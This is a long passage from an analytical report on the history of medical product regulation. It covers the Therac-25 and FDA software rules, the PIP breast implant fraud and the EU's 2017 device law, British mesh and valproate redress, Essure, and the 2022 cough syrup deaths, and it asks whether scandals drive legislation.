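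U.S. Congress' *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990* (1990), which President George H. W. Bush signed on 28 November, addressed this gap. It required hospitals and similar institutions to report when information reasonably suggested that a device had probably contributed to a death or serious injury, and to send in summaries twice a year. Such a rule would have helped in Georgia, where the physicist was suspicious within weeks, and perhaps in Yakima.

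However, the main reason for this part of the law was a series of federal audits. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) warned of severe under-reporting. That finding could not have come from the Therac-25, because GAO's fieldwork, done between March 1985 and January 1986, asked about problems from 1984. The head of GAO later told a House health subcommittee that the FDA knew of fewer than 1% of the device problems in the hospitals studied (Bowsher, *Medical Devices*, 1989). The duty on manufacturers to report problems was not working well either. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that only about a quarter of the companies that the FDA expected to report did so in a given year.

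GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* says that Congress passed the act because hospitals rarely reported problems. It also says that Congress adopted one of GAO's proposals in the act, requiring manufacturers to state each year how many reports they had filed.

The Therac-25 did appear in the evidence before Congress. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), written for the same subcommittee, lists it among 48 recalls in the most serious class. Its entry takes up part of one page, between the entries for a pacemaker and a pacemaker lead, with no sign that GAO considered it more important than the others.

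The same list includes the Björk-Shiley heart valve, which gave legislators much more reason to pay attention. The valve was a disc held in a metal ring by two wire struts. If a strut broke, the disc came loose and the patient was more likely than not to die. The FDA had approved the valve in April 1979, after the strict review that the Therac-25 avoided. Doctors implanted about 81,700 valves before Shiley, the manufacturer, withdrew the device in 1986. By February 1990, the company had reported at least 389 failures and 178 deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Irvine Firm, FDA Assailed Over Faulty Heart Valves*.

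That month the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations held a hearing on its staff report, *The Bjork-Shiley heart valve, earn as you learn* (1990). The report accused Shiley of failing to tell the FDA about some early fractures, and the FDA of ignoring warnings from its Los Angeles office. Shiley replied that it had reported fractures from the first one, and that its valve caused fewer blood clots than competitors' valves did.

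Bush signed the act nine months after the hearing. Besides the reporting duties, it required companies to track certain implants so that they could find the patients if a defect appeared. Tracking suits a valve implanted in tens of thousands of people much better than a machine with 11 known owners. The act also let the FDA order recalls, which would have been useful in both cases. The valve probably helped the law pass and may have shaped these provisions, but the audits were under way years before the hearing. In May 1990, GAO's *Medical Devices* (1990) gave Congress another example, a home breathing monitor for which 70 of the manufacturer's 82 complaint files mentioned a death.

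Hospitals had to start reporting on 28 November 1991, whether or not the FDA had written its regulations, as Jeffrey Cooper explained to anaesthetists in *New Law Requires Hospitals to Report Device-Related Injuries and Deaths* (1991). The FDA had still not published the final regulation in January 1994, and GAO's *Safe Medical Devices* (1994) found that many institutions did not know what they had to report. Manufacturers' reports rose almost fourfold after the law passed, but GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) concluded that the system was not giving the early warning Congress wanted, because the FDA did not follow up the reports systematically.

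### Did the accidents produce the software rules?

In September 1987, a month after the halt ended, the FDA published a draft policy on computer products. Despite the timing, the draft seems unlikely to be connected to the Therac-25, because it mainly dealt with which programs counted as medical devices in their own right. The Therac-25's software was part of a machine the agency already regulated, so the policy would have changed little for AECL. The FDA never completed the draft and later withdrew it.

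The case for a link is stronger with the 1991 guidance on what FDA reviewers should look for in the software of devices going through 510(k). It covered the kinds of development and testing records that the agency had struggled to get from AECL. Leveson and Turner write that the FDA added software to its procedures and guidelines "since" the accidents, but they don't claim that the accidents caused the change. Some experts were also worried beforehand. Medical physicists had set up a group on computers in radiotherapy in 1979, and Frank Houston of the FDA warned in 1985 that many small companies writing life-critical software knew little about safety engineering. The accidents probably gave these people a stronger argument, as a scandal does for Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs.

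In 1996 the FDA issued a regulation on design controls, which required companies to plan, review and test a device's design, including its software. The agency's earlier quality rules had concentrated on manufacturing. To justify the change, it reported that design caused about 44% of the quality problems behind recalls from late 1983 to 1989, and over 90% of the software failures. The Therac-25 recall was one of many in those years. The 1990 act had given the FDA clearer authority over design. GAO's *Medical Technology* (1992) describes another motive, to align American quality rules with international ones. Recall data and trade therefore explain the regulation better than any one accident.

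The FDA's guidance on software validation, completed in 2002, explains how a company should show that software meets users' needs. It cites 3,140 recalls from 1992 to 1998, all after the Therac-25 accidents. The agency attributed 242 of them to software, and in 192 of those the company had introduced the defect while changing a product already on sale. These recalls are enough to explain the guidance without the accidents.

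IEC 62304, the 2006 international standard for developing and maintaining medical software, looks the most like a response to AECL. The original version required companies judging how much harm software could do to assume that it would fail, whereas AECL had assumed a failure rate close to zero. It also allowed lighter requirements where separate hardware reduced the danger. But this resemblance doesn't show why the committee wrote the rules. By 2006 engineers had many other software failures to learn from, and military projects had used some of the same methods for years.

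The evidence linking any of these rules to the Therac-25 is weaker than the evidence linking the 1938 drug act to the poisoned elixir. The clearest legal effect of the accidents was that the FDA used its existing powers to make AECL redesign the machine.

### Software regulation thirty years later

In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) revisited the accidents three decades later and was disappointed. She still praised the FDA's first response but called its later follow-through and its current regulation of medical software weak. In her view, the agency put more effort into collecting reports about accelerators than into preventing accidents. Radiation overdoses had continued, and investigators often blamed operators for accidents caused by badly designed machines.

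Leveson's main objection is that most standards check whether software meets its specification, while most software accidents, she argues, happen because the specification was wrong or incomplete. Companies can also follow a standard and feel that they have done enough. She contrasts this with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, created after the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963, which does not accept predicted probabilities as evidence. The Navy had not lost a submarine in the programme since. Leveson gives good reasons to doubt that the rules of the 1990s and 2000s solved the problem, but she gives no accident rate for medical devices, so we cannot tell from her article whether the rules reduced the harm.

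The FDA now applies much of this system to AI. By January 2025 it had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, many of which help doctors to read medical images. Nearly all came through 510(k), as the Therac-25 had. In draft guidance that month, the FDA asked manufacturers to describe the data behind a model, how it performs in different groups of patients and how they plan to monitor it after sale.

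AI models also raise the problem of updates. Under guidance the FDA completed in December 2024, a company can describe in advance how it intends to change a model and test each change. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This saves time, but the agency's recall figures from the 1990s suggest that software defects most often enter through changes, so the safety of this approach depends largely on whether the agreed tests would catch them.

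Other recent decisions reduced the FDA's involvement or reorganised its rules. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance so that more wellness products and more software that advises doctors could be sold without its review. The next month a regulation based on an international quality standard replaced the 1996 regulation, though companies must still control their designs. People do not usually attribute these policies to a scandal.

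Reports of harm remain important for devices that reach the market by comparison with existing ones, and GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) still urged the FDA to address limitations in its oversight of recalls. AI may make such reports harder to obtain. The Therac-25 left burns that eventually made doctors suspicious. If a program misses a tumour on a scan, the doctor may miss it too, and by the time the cancer is found, it may not occur to anyone to report the software.

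## PIP breast implants and the European device law of 2017

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a manufacturer in the south of France, filled breast implants with unapproved silicone and hid this from its certifier for about nine years. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, began work on replacing the EU's old device directive in 2008, two years before the fraud came to light. Even so, people often treat the fraud as the origin of the replacement, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. *Medical Device Apps*, an introduction to the rules for software developers, gives safety problems, especially PIP, as the reason the EU replaced the directive.

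### How PIP deceived its certifier

PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. TÜV had certified implants filled with a medical-grade gel from an outside supplier. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with a gel it mixed itself from much cheaper industrial silicone.

Under the rules of the time, the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, checked PIP's procedures and did not have to test finished implants. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), PIP gave the auditors design files, batch records and manufacturing instructions that named the approved gel, and hid anything that pointed to a different gel. This account is TÜV's own defence, though the French criminal courts also treated TÜV as a victim of the fraud. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance,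 so PIP's staff had time to remove the evidence.

Checking PIP's purchase records might have exposed the fraud without any laboratory test. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made. TÜV had never inspected the company's business records.

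Stricter document review had not helped. In February 2003 the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class, an amendment listed by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. PIP now had to submit a detailed design file. TÜV approved it in 2004, but the file described a gel that PIP was mostly not using.

The FDA inspected PIP's factory in 2000, when the company wanted to go on selling saline implants in the United States, and sent it a warning letter about its manufacturing that June. The letter did not concern the silicone gel, but it was a reason to distrust the factory. European certification nevertheless continued for another ten years.

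French surgeons noticed an unusual number of ruptures and reported them to the national regulator. Its inspectors went to the factory in March 2010, found the unapproved silicone and stopped sales at the end of the month. TÜV suspended its certificates, and the British regulator issued an alert on 31 March.

### Two disclosures and an uncertain harm

About 300,000 women in 65 countries had received PIP implants, including about 30,000 in France and 47,000 in Britain. The detection lag is hard to measure because any brand of implant can rupture, and nobody knows which rupture the fraud caused first. The lag was about nine years if counted from the switch to the cheaper gel.

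The medical harm was probably smaller than the early headlines suggested. A British expert group under Bruce Keogh, the medical director of the National Health Service, reported in June 2012 that the gel was not toxic and found no link with cancer, although DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants* mentions possible cases of breast cancer and even deaths from toxicity. The group did find that PIP implants ruptured about twice as often as others. It estimated that 15% to 30% failed within ten years, compared with 10% to 14% for other brands. Many women therefore needed an operation they would otherwise have avoided, and others had to decide whether to have an intact implant removed.

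The disclosure of March 2010 caused little political reaction outside France. Political pressure came in December 2011, after a Frenchwoman with PIP implants had died of a rare lymphoma and the French government advised women to have the implants removed. On the same day, Britain's chief medical officer advised against routine removal. According to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025), the device rules were under "intense scrutiny" from the media and politicians by late 2011. As with thalidomide, officials had known the essential facts for some time before a news story made them urgent.

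France passed a law on the safety of health products six days after its advice to women, but legislators had written it in response to a different scandal, over the diabetes drug Mediator.

### Prison for the founder, and a long dispute over TÜV

In 2013 a court in Marseille convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and four other executives of fraud, and sentenced Mas to four years in prison. The convictions became final in 2018, and Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reported that the same ruling recognised TÜV as a victim.

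PIP had gone bankrupt, so thousands of women sued TÜV instead. A French court ordered it to pay damages in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the order. About 1,700 women faced having to repay their compensation until France's highest court overturned the appeal ruling (Medical Xpress, *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants*, 2018). In 2021 the appeal court in Aix ruled for more than 13,000 women, and one in Paris ruled for 2,700. Olivier Aumaître, the lawyer for the Paris group, said the decision "definitively" ended any doubt about TÜV's responsibility (Cyprus Mail, 2021).

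Two years later the highest court quashed all or part of three appeal rulings from 2021 and sent the dispute to a court in Lyon. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023), however, describes an award to 13 women that averaged €16,555 each.

The main legal issue was how closely a certifier must check a manufacturer. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. TÜV Rheinland emphasises this part of the judgment. But the court also held that a notified body must act if it has evidence that a device may not comply. In January and June 2024 France's highest court went further against the certifier. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, the court's position was that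 a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect.

Compensation also depended on where a woman had her operation. PIP's insurance covered only operations in France, and in 2020 the Court of Justice ruled against a German patient who had tried to claim on it.

### The revision before and after the scandal

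The EU had regulated devices through three directives from the 1990s. By 2008 the Commission thought they needed an overhaul, partly because, as Fraser and colleagues explain, the directives' rules on clinical evidence were too weak. That year it held a public consultation that raised the supervision of notified bodies and a possible role for the EU's medicines agency in reviewing the riskiest devices, so both ideas were on the agenda before the PIP scandal.

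The scandal's clearest effect was a joint action plan that the Commission and national governments began in February 2012 without needing a new law. Governments agreed to re-examine the notified bodies they had designated, monitor devices on sale more closely and share reports of harm. Teams from several countries then began to inspect notified bodies together.

In September 2013 the Commission adopted binding rules on how governments designate and supervise notified bodies. It also recommended that these bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years and compare the quantities of crucial raw materials with the number of finished products. TÜV had not made this comparison. The recommendation was not binding, but notified bodies now had a reason to follow it because governments were reviewing their designations. The most direct response to the fraud came about three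 and a half years after the French inspection and about three and a half years before the new law.

PIP also affected the draft law. Before publishing its proposal in September 2012, the Commission checked the text against the PIP case to see whether the new rules would have exposed the fraud. The proposal required notified bodies to inspect factories unannounced and to test samples. Most of its other subjects, such as clinical evidence, a central database and device tracing, came from the earlier review.

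### Why Europe did not create a drug-style agency

In June 2012 the European Parliament called for a more radical change, a system of premarket authorisation for the riskier devices that would be closer to the way the EU approves many medicines. Unlike notified bodies, a public agency would not have depended on manufacturers choosing it over a competitor. It could also have applied one standard across Europe, where the quality of certification varied from country to country.

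The Commission rejected the idea, mainly because of cost and delay. A central agency would have needed a large new staff with expertise in everything from pacemakers to software, and it might have had to approve each of the small changes that companies often make to their devices. Manufacturers added that Europeans could get innovative devices several years before Americans could. According to the European Commission's evaluation, studies at the time did find such a gap, but early access sometimes meant that devices were sold with too little evidence and later withdrawn.

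Opponents of an agency also argued, correctly, that officials reading PIP's false file would have approved the implants just as TÜV did. They concluded that an agency would not have stopped PIP, but an agency can also have its own inspectors, and the FDA's had found fault with the factory in 2000. The argument is weaker still for devices that were dangerous even when made as described, because a stricter reviewer could have asked for better evidence.

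Lobbying probably mattered too. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists argued in 2018 that lobbying had blocked European safety checks on dangerous implants. Companies had a commercial interest in keeping the faster system, though this does not make their argument about access wrong.

Parliament and the member governments eventually settled on a compromise. For certain high-risk devices, a panel of independent experts gives an opinion on the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence, but the notified body still decides whether to issue the certificate. The European Medicines Agency now supports these panels.

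The dispute over high-risk devices was one reason the negotiations took almost five years. Parliament settled its position in April 2014, just before an election. The governments did not agree on theirs until 2015, and the two sides reached a deal in May 2016. Parliament gave its final approval on 5 April 2017, seven years after the French inspection.

Kingdon's theory predicts a faster result, since the Commission had already been preparing the reform for years when the public became alarmed. PIP may even have slowed the reform by reviving the argument about a central agency. The measures of 2012 and 2013 may also have made a new law seem less urgent, as Britain's voluntary drug committee perhaps did after thalidomide. But any device law would have been slow because it needed agreement among 28 governments, so it is hard to say how much either factor mattered.

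### Hips, mesh and the rules on clinical evidence

Scandals over hip replacements and surgical mesh also contributed to the law. In August 2010, five months after the French inspection, the American company DePuy recalled a metal-on-metal hip replacement that surgeons had implanted in about 93,000 people. As the metal ball moved in its metal socket, the surfaces shed particles of cobalt and chromium, which can damage the surrounding muscle and bone. About one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Surgical mesh, which doctors used to treat prolapse and incontinence in women, also injured patients. The European Commission cites PIP implants, metal-on-metal hips and surgical mesh as evidence that the old rules let some unsafe devices onto the market.

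Unlike PIP, DePuy had disclosed the design of its hips, but the old rules let companies rely heavily on data from similar devices instead of running their own trials, much as the American 510(k) route does. A small change in the shape of a hip joint can greatly affect how fast it wears. The 2017 regulation therefore requires clinical trials for most new implants and other high-risk devices. To rely on data from a competitor's implant instead, a company needs a contract giving it full access to the competitor's technical file, which few competitors would sign.

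| What the 2017 regulation requires | Connection with PIP | Connection with other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced audits at least every five years, with tests of sample devices | Direct, because PIP prepared for announced visits | Poor manufacturing in general |
| For the highest-risk devices, a comparison of materials bought with devices made, where appropriate | Direct, because PIP bought too little approved gel | Little |
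| Joint assessment of notified bodies by national and EU experts | Partial, because TÜV missed the fraud | Uneven certification across Europe |
| Clinical trials for most new implants | Little, because PIP's documents described a different product | Direct for metal-on-metal hips and mesh |
| A unique code for each device and a card for patients with implants | Would have helped women find out which brand they had | Recalls of hips and other implants |
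| Enough financial cover for a manufacturer's likely liabilities | Direct, because PIP went bankrupt with little insurance | Any injury caused by a small company |

The law therefore fits its scandals more closely than the American acts of 1962 and 1976 fit theirs, but PIP explains only part of it. The rules on clinical evidence are among the most expensive for manufacturers, and they would have done very little to stop PIP, because a trial could have used implants with the approved gel while the factory sold implants with unapproved gel.

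Even the provisions that address the fraud directly have limits. The law requires at least one unannounced audit every five years, whereas the 2013 recommendation set an interval of three years. Manufacturers still choose and pay notified bodies, so *Natural hydrogels R&D process*, a review for developers of medical materials, overstates the change when it describes these bodies as turning from "industry partners" into "policing bodies".

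### Postponements and a shortage of certifiers

The regulation's main requirements were due to apply from 26 May 2020, but the EU postponed them for a year so that hospitals, authorities and manufacturers could concentrate on the COVID-19 pandemic.

The law's treatment of existing products caused a more lasting problem. Manufacturers had to get new certificates even for devices that had been on sale for decades, whereas the American law of 1976 had in practice exempted existing devices for many years. Notified bodies could not issue the new certificates until they had themselves been designated again under stricter rules. Too few bodies had this designation in the early years, and companies warned that hospitals would lose products whose old certificates ran out.

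In 2023 the EU therefore extended the deadlines to December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones, on certain conditions. The shortage has since eased. The European Commission judges that notified bodies now have about the capacity they had under the old directives, though they have more to check for each device. In October 2025 another 12 applications for designation were pending.

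The public database was also late. The Commission had expected it to be fully working and compulsory between 2022 and 2024. Companies did not have to start using four of its six parts until May 2026, and the part for reports of harm was to come later. That part would have been particularly useful in a case like PIP, in which surgeons in several countries were seeing the same ruptures.

It is unclear how many products the law drove off the market. The European Commission reports a risk that critical devices could disappear, especially those for rare diseases and other small groups of patients. But data on withdrawals before 2017 are too poor to compare with later figures, and companies also drop products that sell badly or have been replaced by newer models. The EU took manufacturers' warnings seriously enough to change the deadlines, but those warnings do not establish how many treatments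 were lost.

### The proposal to loosen the law

On 16 December 2025, before the transition ended, the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists the changes commentators have noticed most. Some devices would move to a lower risk class, certificates would no longer need renewal every five years, breakthrough devices would get their own route, and notified bodies would have to follow more predictable timetables. The proposal would also change how the EU's AI Act applies to medical devices that contain AI.

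The European Parliament's public health committee kept most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. In early December 2026, Parliament and the member governments still had to agree on a final text, so the 2017 law remained in force.

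This is what we would expect from Coffee's account of financial reform, in which the industry regains influence once public anger has faded. It counts against Romano's one-way ratchet. Still, the Commission had practical reasons to act, and some of the changes have little to do with PIP. Ending the five-year renewals would not by itself recreate the gap that PIP exploited, since PIP's documents had satisfied the auditors for years. Cutting back surprise visits or tests of finished products would be much riskier.

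### Too weak or too strict?

Jarman, Rozenblum and Huang (2020), in *Neither protective nor harmonized*, argue that the reform left the basic problems in place. They acknowledge stricter requirements before sale and better surveillance afterwards, but conclude that the market was still fragmented and patients still at risk. They expected the status quo to continue unless the law's implementation had strong support. They were forecasting, because they published ten months before the regulation began to apply.

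The European Commission's evaluation found that supervision of notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices, remained uneven, and that these bodies and national authorities interpreted the same requirements differently. When authorities disagree about whether a product is a medical device at all, the voluntary procedure for settling the matter takes 347 days on average. The evaluation attributes this to a lack of staff and to the result not being binding.

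Accountability is also still weak. The regulation requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but national law determines whether an injured patient can sue one. The PIP cases suggest that a patient could wait more than ten years to find out.

Industry groups think the law went too far. MedTech Europe, the main trade association, has broadly welcomed the changes proposed for the sister law on diagnostic tests, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. In the Commission's public consultation, about three-quarters of respondents disagreed that the EU had a robust, transparent, predictable and sustainable system for devices, and fewer than 20% thought the new laws had done much for trust. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond. *Legal and Regulatory Challenges for Emerging Regenerative Medicine Solutions for Diabetes* reports that some critics call the system both burdensome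 for manufacturers and insufficiently protective of patients.

The two objections are compatible, because the EU demanded much more checking before it had enough people to do it. The evidence for this shortage is strong, and it is a clearer argument for simpler procedures and better-staffed authorities than for lower safety standards. It is much harder to tell whether patients are safer. The European Commission notes that no major safety crisis has occurred since the new laws came in, but many devices are still on sale under the old certificates, and problems could go undetected for years, as PIP's fraud did for nine.

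## Rules without scandals and scandals without rules

Thalidomide, the Dalkon Shield, Therac-25 and the PIP implants cannot show how often scandals lead to laws, because people remember them partly for the laws that followed. Medical products injure people every year, so a historian who starts from a law and looks backwards will nearly always find an earlier harm, but will miss the scandals that led to nothing, a problem called selection bias.

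A fair test needs four groups of cases:

| | Legislators passed a law | Legislators passed no law |
|---|---|---|
| **Scandal** | The poisoned elixir of 1937; thalidomide in the United States | The Essure contraceptive |
| **No scandal** | The American user-fee act of 1992; the Cures Act of 2016 | Most products in most years |

A hypothetical example shows why all four combinations of scandal and law matter. Suppose a researcher follows 40 kinds of medical product for ten years, which makes 400 product-years. Scandals break in 80 of them, and eight of those scandals lead to a law. Legislators pass two more laws in the 320 product-years without a scandal. Scandals then account for 80% of the laws, but only 10% of scandals lead to a law. A law is still 16 times as likely after a scandal as in a quiet year. A forecast of what will follow the next scandal needs the 10% figure, which a history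 of famous laws can't supply because it leaves out the scandals that led to no law.

Filling in the table with real cases is much harder, because researchers would have to agree on what counts as a scandal and how long to wait for a law. Many scandals may have led to no law. In 1989 the audit office of Congress listed 48 device recalls in the most serious class, and few of those devices appear in histories of legislation. Not every recall is a scandal, so this is only a rough indication.

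### Laws for a single market and faster approval

The European device directives of 1990 and 1993 came mainly from manufacturers who wanted one set of rules, although the process began with a faulty product. In 1975 and 1976 the FDA recalled some Xytron pacemakers, made by the American company Medtronic, because moisture was getting in and the batteries were running down. Alan Howard, Medtronic's new legal director for Europe, asked several health ministries what the recall meant for the company there. He told Fraser and colleagues that most of the ministries did not know what a device recall was.

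Pacemaker manufacturers formed a trade association in 1978 and approached the European Commission in the mid-1980s. The Commission had no expertise in devices, so it hired an engineer whom another industry association had nominated. It also had its own reason to act, because it wanted to complete the single market by 1992 and learned between 1988 and 1990 of 25 sets of draft national rules that could have divided that market. During the negotiations, Germany argued that devices, like drugs, should go through clinical trials. The directives did not require trials, partly because an enforcement agency seemed too expensive. The result fits Stigler's view that industries obtain the rules that suit them.

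Some evidence points the other way. People who worked on the directives told Fraser and colleagues that deaths from the Björk-Shiley heart valve also influenced the debate. In 1978 the manufacturer changed the angle of a welded strut from 60 to 70 degrees. The share of valves that broke rose from 0.6% to 3.9%, and the company sold the new version only outside the United States. Fractures in the two versions eventually killed about 800 people.

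The Commission kept no records of how the first directives came about, so the case for the valve's influence rests on what people remembered decades later. The law's content suggests the influence was small. Heart valves came under the 1993 directive, which opens with the needs of the internal market. The directive let manufacturers rely on data from an "equivalent" device, and some products reached the market in the early years without any clinical data. Legislators who were mainly worried about a badly tested valve would probably have required more clinical evidence.

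The EU later tightened these rules without waiting for a scandal. In 2002 an expert group found that manufacturers and notified bodies were not properly applying the requirements on clinical data. A 2007 amendment required a clinical evaluation for every device, three years before the PIP fraud was discovered.

In the United States, several laws aimed to speed up approval. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay the FDA to review their applications, and the agency uses the money to hire reviewers and meet deadlines. Companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, wanted faster decisions. In the AIDS crisis, patients complained that they could not get drugs, not that a product had injured them.

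No scandal prompted the user-fee law, but it expires every five years unless Congress renews it, which gives legislators a regular opportunity to respond to scandals. In 2007 they used a renewal to give the FDA more power over drugs already on sale, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 loosened the rules further. It created a faster route for "breakthrough" devices and required the FDA to consider wider use of evidence from ordinary medical practice. It also took some software, including many wellness apps, out of the legal definition of a device. The act included money for medical research, which helped it win support from universities and patient groups as well as companies. Both American laws count against Romano's claim that regulation is a one-way ratchet, although she was writing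 about finance.

### Mesh, valproate and the Cumberlege review

In Britain, pelvic mesh harmed more people than thalidomide but has led to much less legislation. According to the Patient Safety Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026), mesh harmed about 10,000 patients, some of whom live with severe pain or have lost their mobility. The report also describes the damage from valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder that can seriously harm a fetus. Up to 20,000 children in England were exposed to it in the womb between 1973 and 2017.

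In February 2018 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, asked Baroness Julia Cumberlege to review how the health system had responded to patients' complaints about these two products and Primodos, a hormonal pregnancy test. Her report, *First Do No Harm*, came out on 8 July 2020 and made nine main recommendations. The table draws on the UK government's *Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review* (2022) and on later statements by ministers and the commissioner.

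| Recommendation | Latest position |
|---|---|
| Apologise to the families | The government did so the next day |
| Appoint a patient safety commissioner | Henrietta Hughes started in September 2022 |
| Create an agency to compensate people whom medicines and devices harm | The government refused |
| Set up a payment scheme for each of the three products | The government refused in 2021; it has made no decision on a later proposal for mesh and valproate |
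| Open specialist centres | Nine treat mesh patients; the government rejected a similar network for medicines in pregnancy |
| Reform the medicines and devices regulator | Work was continuing in December 2025 |
| Record every implanted device in a central database | A registry was running by December 2025, and hospitals must contribute data |
| Make industry disclose payments to doctors and hospitals | Ministers gained the power to require this in 2022, but in mid-December 2025 they had still not published their response to a public consultation on it |
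| Set up a taskforce to carry out the review | The government refused |

In December 2025 a health minister told Parliament that the government had accepted seven of the nine recommendations, at least in part, and had carried out four. *Sodium Valproate and Surgical Mesh Implants* (2025), on the parliamentary records site Parallel Parliament, reproduces his answer, which gave no timetable for the others. In an update three years earlier, the government had counted only six as accepted.

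The commissioner's post needed a new law, and a suitable bill was already before Parliament. Ministers had introduced the Medicines and Medical Devices Bill in early 2020 to replace powers Britain was losing by leaving the EU. The BMJ's *A patient safety commissioner* (2021) reports that in November Cumberlege called the government's progress "woeful" and proposed an amendment to create the post. The government announced its own amendment in December, and the House of Commons approved it on 27 January 2021, less than seven months after the review.

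There was no such bill for compensation. Patients could already sue, but of 1,252 legal cases over mesh between 2014 and 2024, 356 led to damages and 678 ended without any. After refusing the review's payment schemes, the government asked Hughes to suggest how it could compensate mesh and valproate patients. In February 2024 she proposed a fixed interim payment, followed by a larger one based on each person's needs.

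Groups such as Sling the Mesh kept campaigning, and members of Parliament submitted more than 150 written questions on the two products in one year. The health department eventually told Hughes that it had no authority to pay compensation, which was up to the Treasury and the prime minister's office. In June 2026 she used her legal powers to demand information by mid-July. The reply came on 2 December and contained neither a decision nor a firm timetable, according to the Patient Safety Commissioner's *Government’s long-awaited response on redress a missed opportunity* (2026).

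The same review, patients and Parliament produced a law on the commissioner within months but no decision on payments after six years. This supports Kingdon's view that a pending bill helps. But a commissioner who can demand information and publish recommendations also costs far less than payments to thousands of families, and we cannot tell from this case which difference mattered more. Patients were well organised throughout, so a lack of campaigning does not explain the delay on payments.

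A new law was also less necessary for safety than for compensation. The regulator already had the power to restrict valproate, and it introduced a rule that two specialists must agree before a new patient under 55 can take it. Mesh was one of the scandals behind the EU's 2017 medical device law, but that law began to apply only after Britain had left the EU.

Primodos has not been clearly linked to the harm blamed on it. An expert group found in 2017 that there was not enough evidence that it caused birth defects or miscarriages, and in 2023 a judge dismissed claims by more than 170 people. Cumberlege's review nevertheless concluded that doctors should have stopped using hormone pregnancy tests like it from 1967. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to "get justice" for the victims, and a committee planned to question a minister on 16 December 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Primodos*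 (2026). Doubt about the cause may explain why these families have received nothing, but it does not explain the delay over mesh and valproate, which doctors accept can do serious harm.

### Essure

Essure was a small metal coil that a doctor placed in each fallopian tube to make a woman permanently infertile. The FDA gave it premarket approval in 2002. Thousands of women later reported problems such as pain and bleeding, and in some cases the coil had pierced the womb or a tube. Many of them met on Facebook, where one group had 24,000 members, according to *Essure and Congress*, a sympathetic opinion piece in the Philadelphia Inquirer.

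The group persuaded Representative Michael Fitzpatrick to introduce the E-Free Act in November 2015. The bill would have made the FDA withdraw its approval. ProPublica's *H.R.3920* lists seven co-sponsors, and the bill never got out of committee. In June 2016 two House members proposed a broader bill that would have let patients sue under state law over any medical device. Premarket approval protected the manufacturer, Bayer, from most kinds of lawsuit, according to the National Center for Health Research's *Women’s Health Bills Are Now in Committee*. Congress did not pass this bill either. A few months later the same Congress passed the Cures Act, which made it easier for some new devices to reach patients.

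Meanwhile, the FDA used powers it already had. In February 2016 it announced a new safety study of Essure and a boxed warning, its most prominent kind (Mezher (2019), in *FDA Updates on Essure Postmarketing Study*). In April 2018 it limited sales to doctors who agreed to go through a checklist of risks with each patient. Three months later, Bayer said that at the end of the year it would stop selling Essure in the United States, the last country where it was available (Perrone and Tanner (2018), in *Bayer to stop sales of birth control device tied to injuries*). Bayer blamed falling sales and said the device's benefits still outweighed its risks. The warnings and the campaign probably helped reduce those sales, though Bayer did not say so.

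Essure's victims were organised, but they had no older bill with broad support to build on. The manufacturer also disputed how dangerous the device was. Essure had passed the FDA's strictest review, so Congress could not respond by closing an obvious gap in the approval system, as it had in 1938. The limit on lawsuits was a real gap that the FDA could not fill, but it protected every company with an approved device, so the whole industry had a reason to defend it. Once Bayer stopped selling Essure, a bill to withdraw its approval also had little point.

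### The cough syrup poisonings of 2022

In 2022, about 70 children in the Gambia died after taking cough syrups contaminated with diethylene glycol, the solvent that had killed Americans in 1937. The Gambia had no laboratory that could check the quality of medicines, and the poison was detected in tests supported by the World Health Organization. The syrups came from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, an Indian company. Fraser and colleagues note that some of its products had already failed quality tests in India.

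The Indian government disputed the link and said its own samples had met the standard. But from June 2023 it required tests on cough syrups before export, through an administrative order rather than a new statute. The order did not cover syrups sold in India. In 2025, contaminated syrup killed more than 20 children in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh.

In 1937 the victims, the company and the legislature were all in one country. In 2022 the bereaved parents were in the Gambia, while the government with power over the factory was in India and faced much less pressure from them. The main problem in 1937 was that selling a poisonous medicine was legal in the United States, whereas Indian law already prohibited contaminated medicines in 2022. India needed better enforcement, and the Gambia needed a laboratory. A new statute would not have provided either without money and staff.

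### Has regulation almost always been reactive?

These cases weaken Fraser and colleagues' conclusion that regulation has "almost always" been a reaction. Their narrative review went through the first American and European laws in order, using documents and interviews with people who had helped write some of them. This is a good way to find out where a particular law came from, but because they started from laws that exist, they could not measure how often a scandal leads to one.

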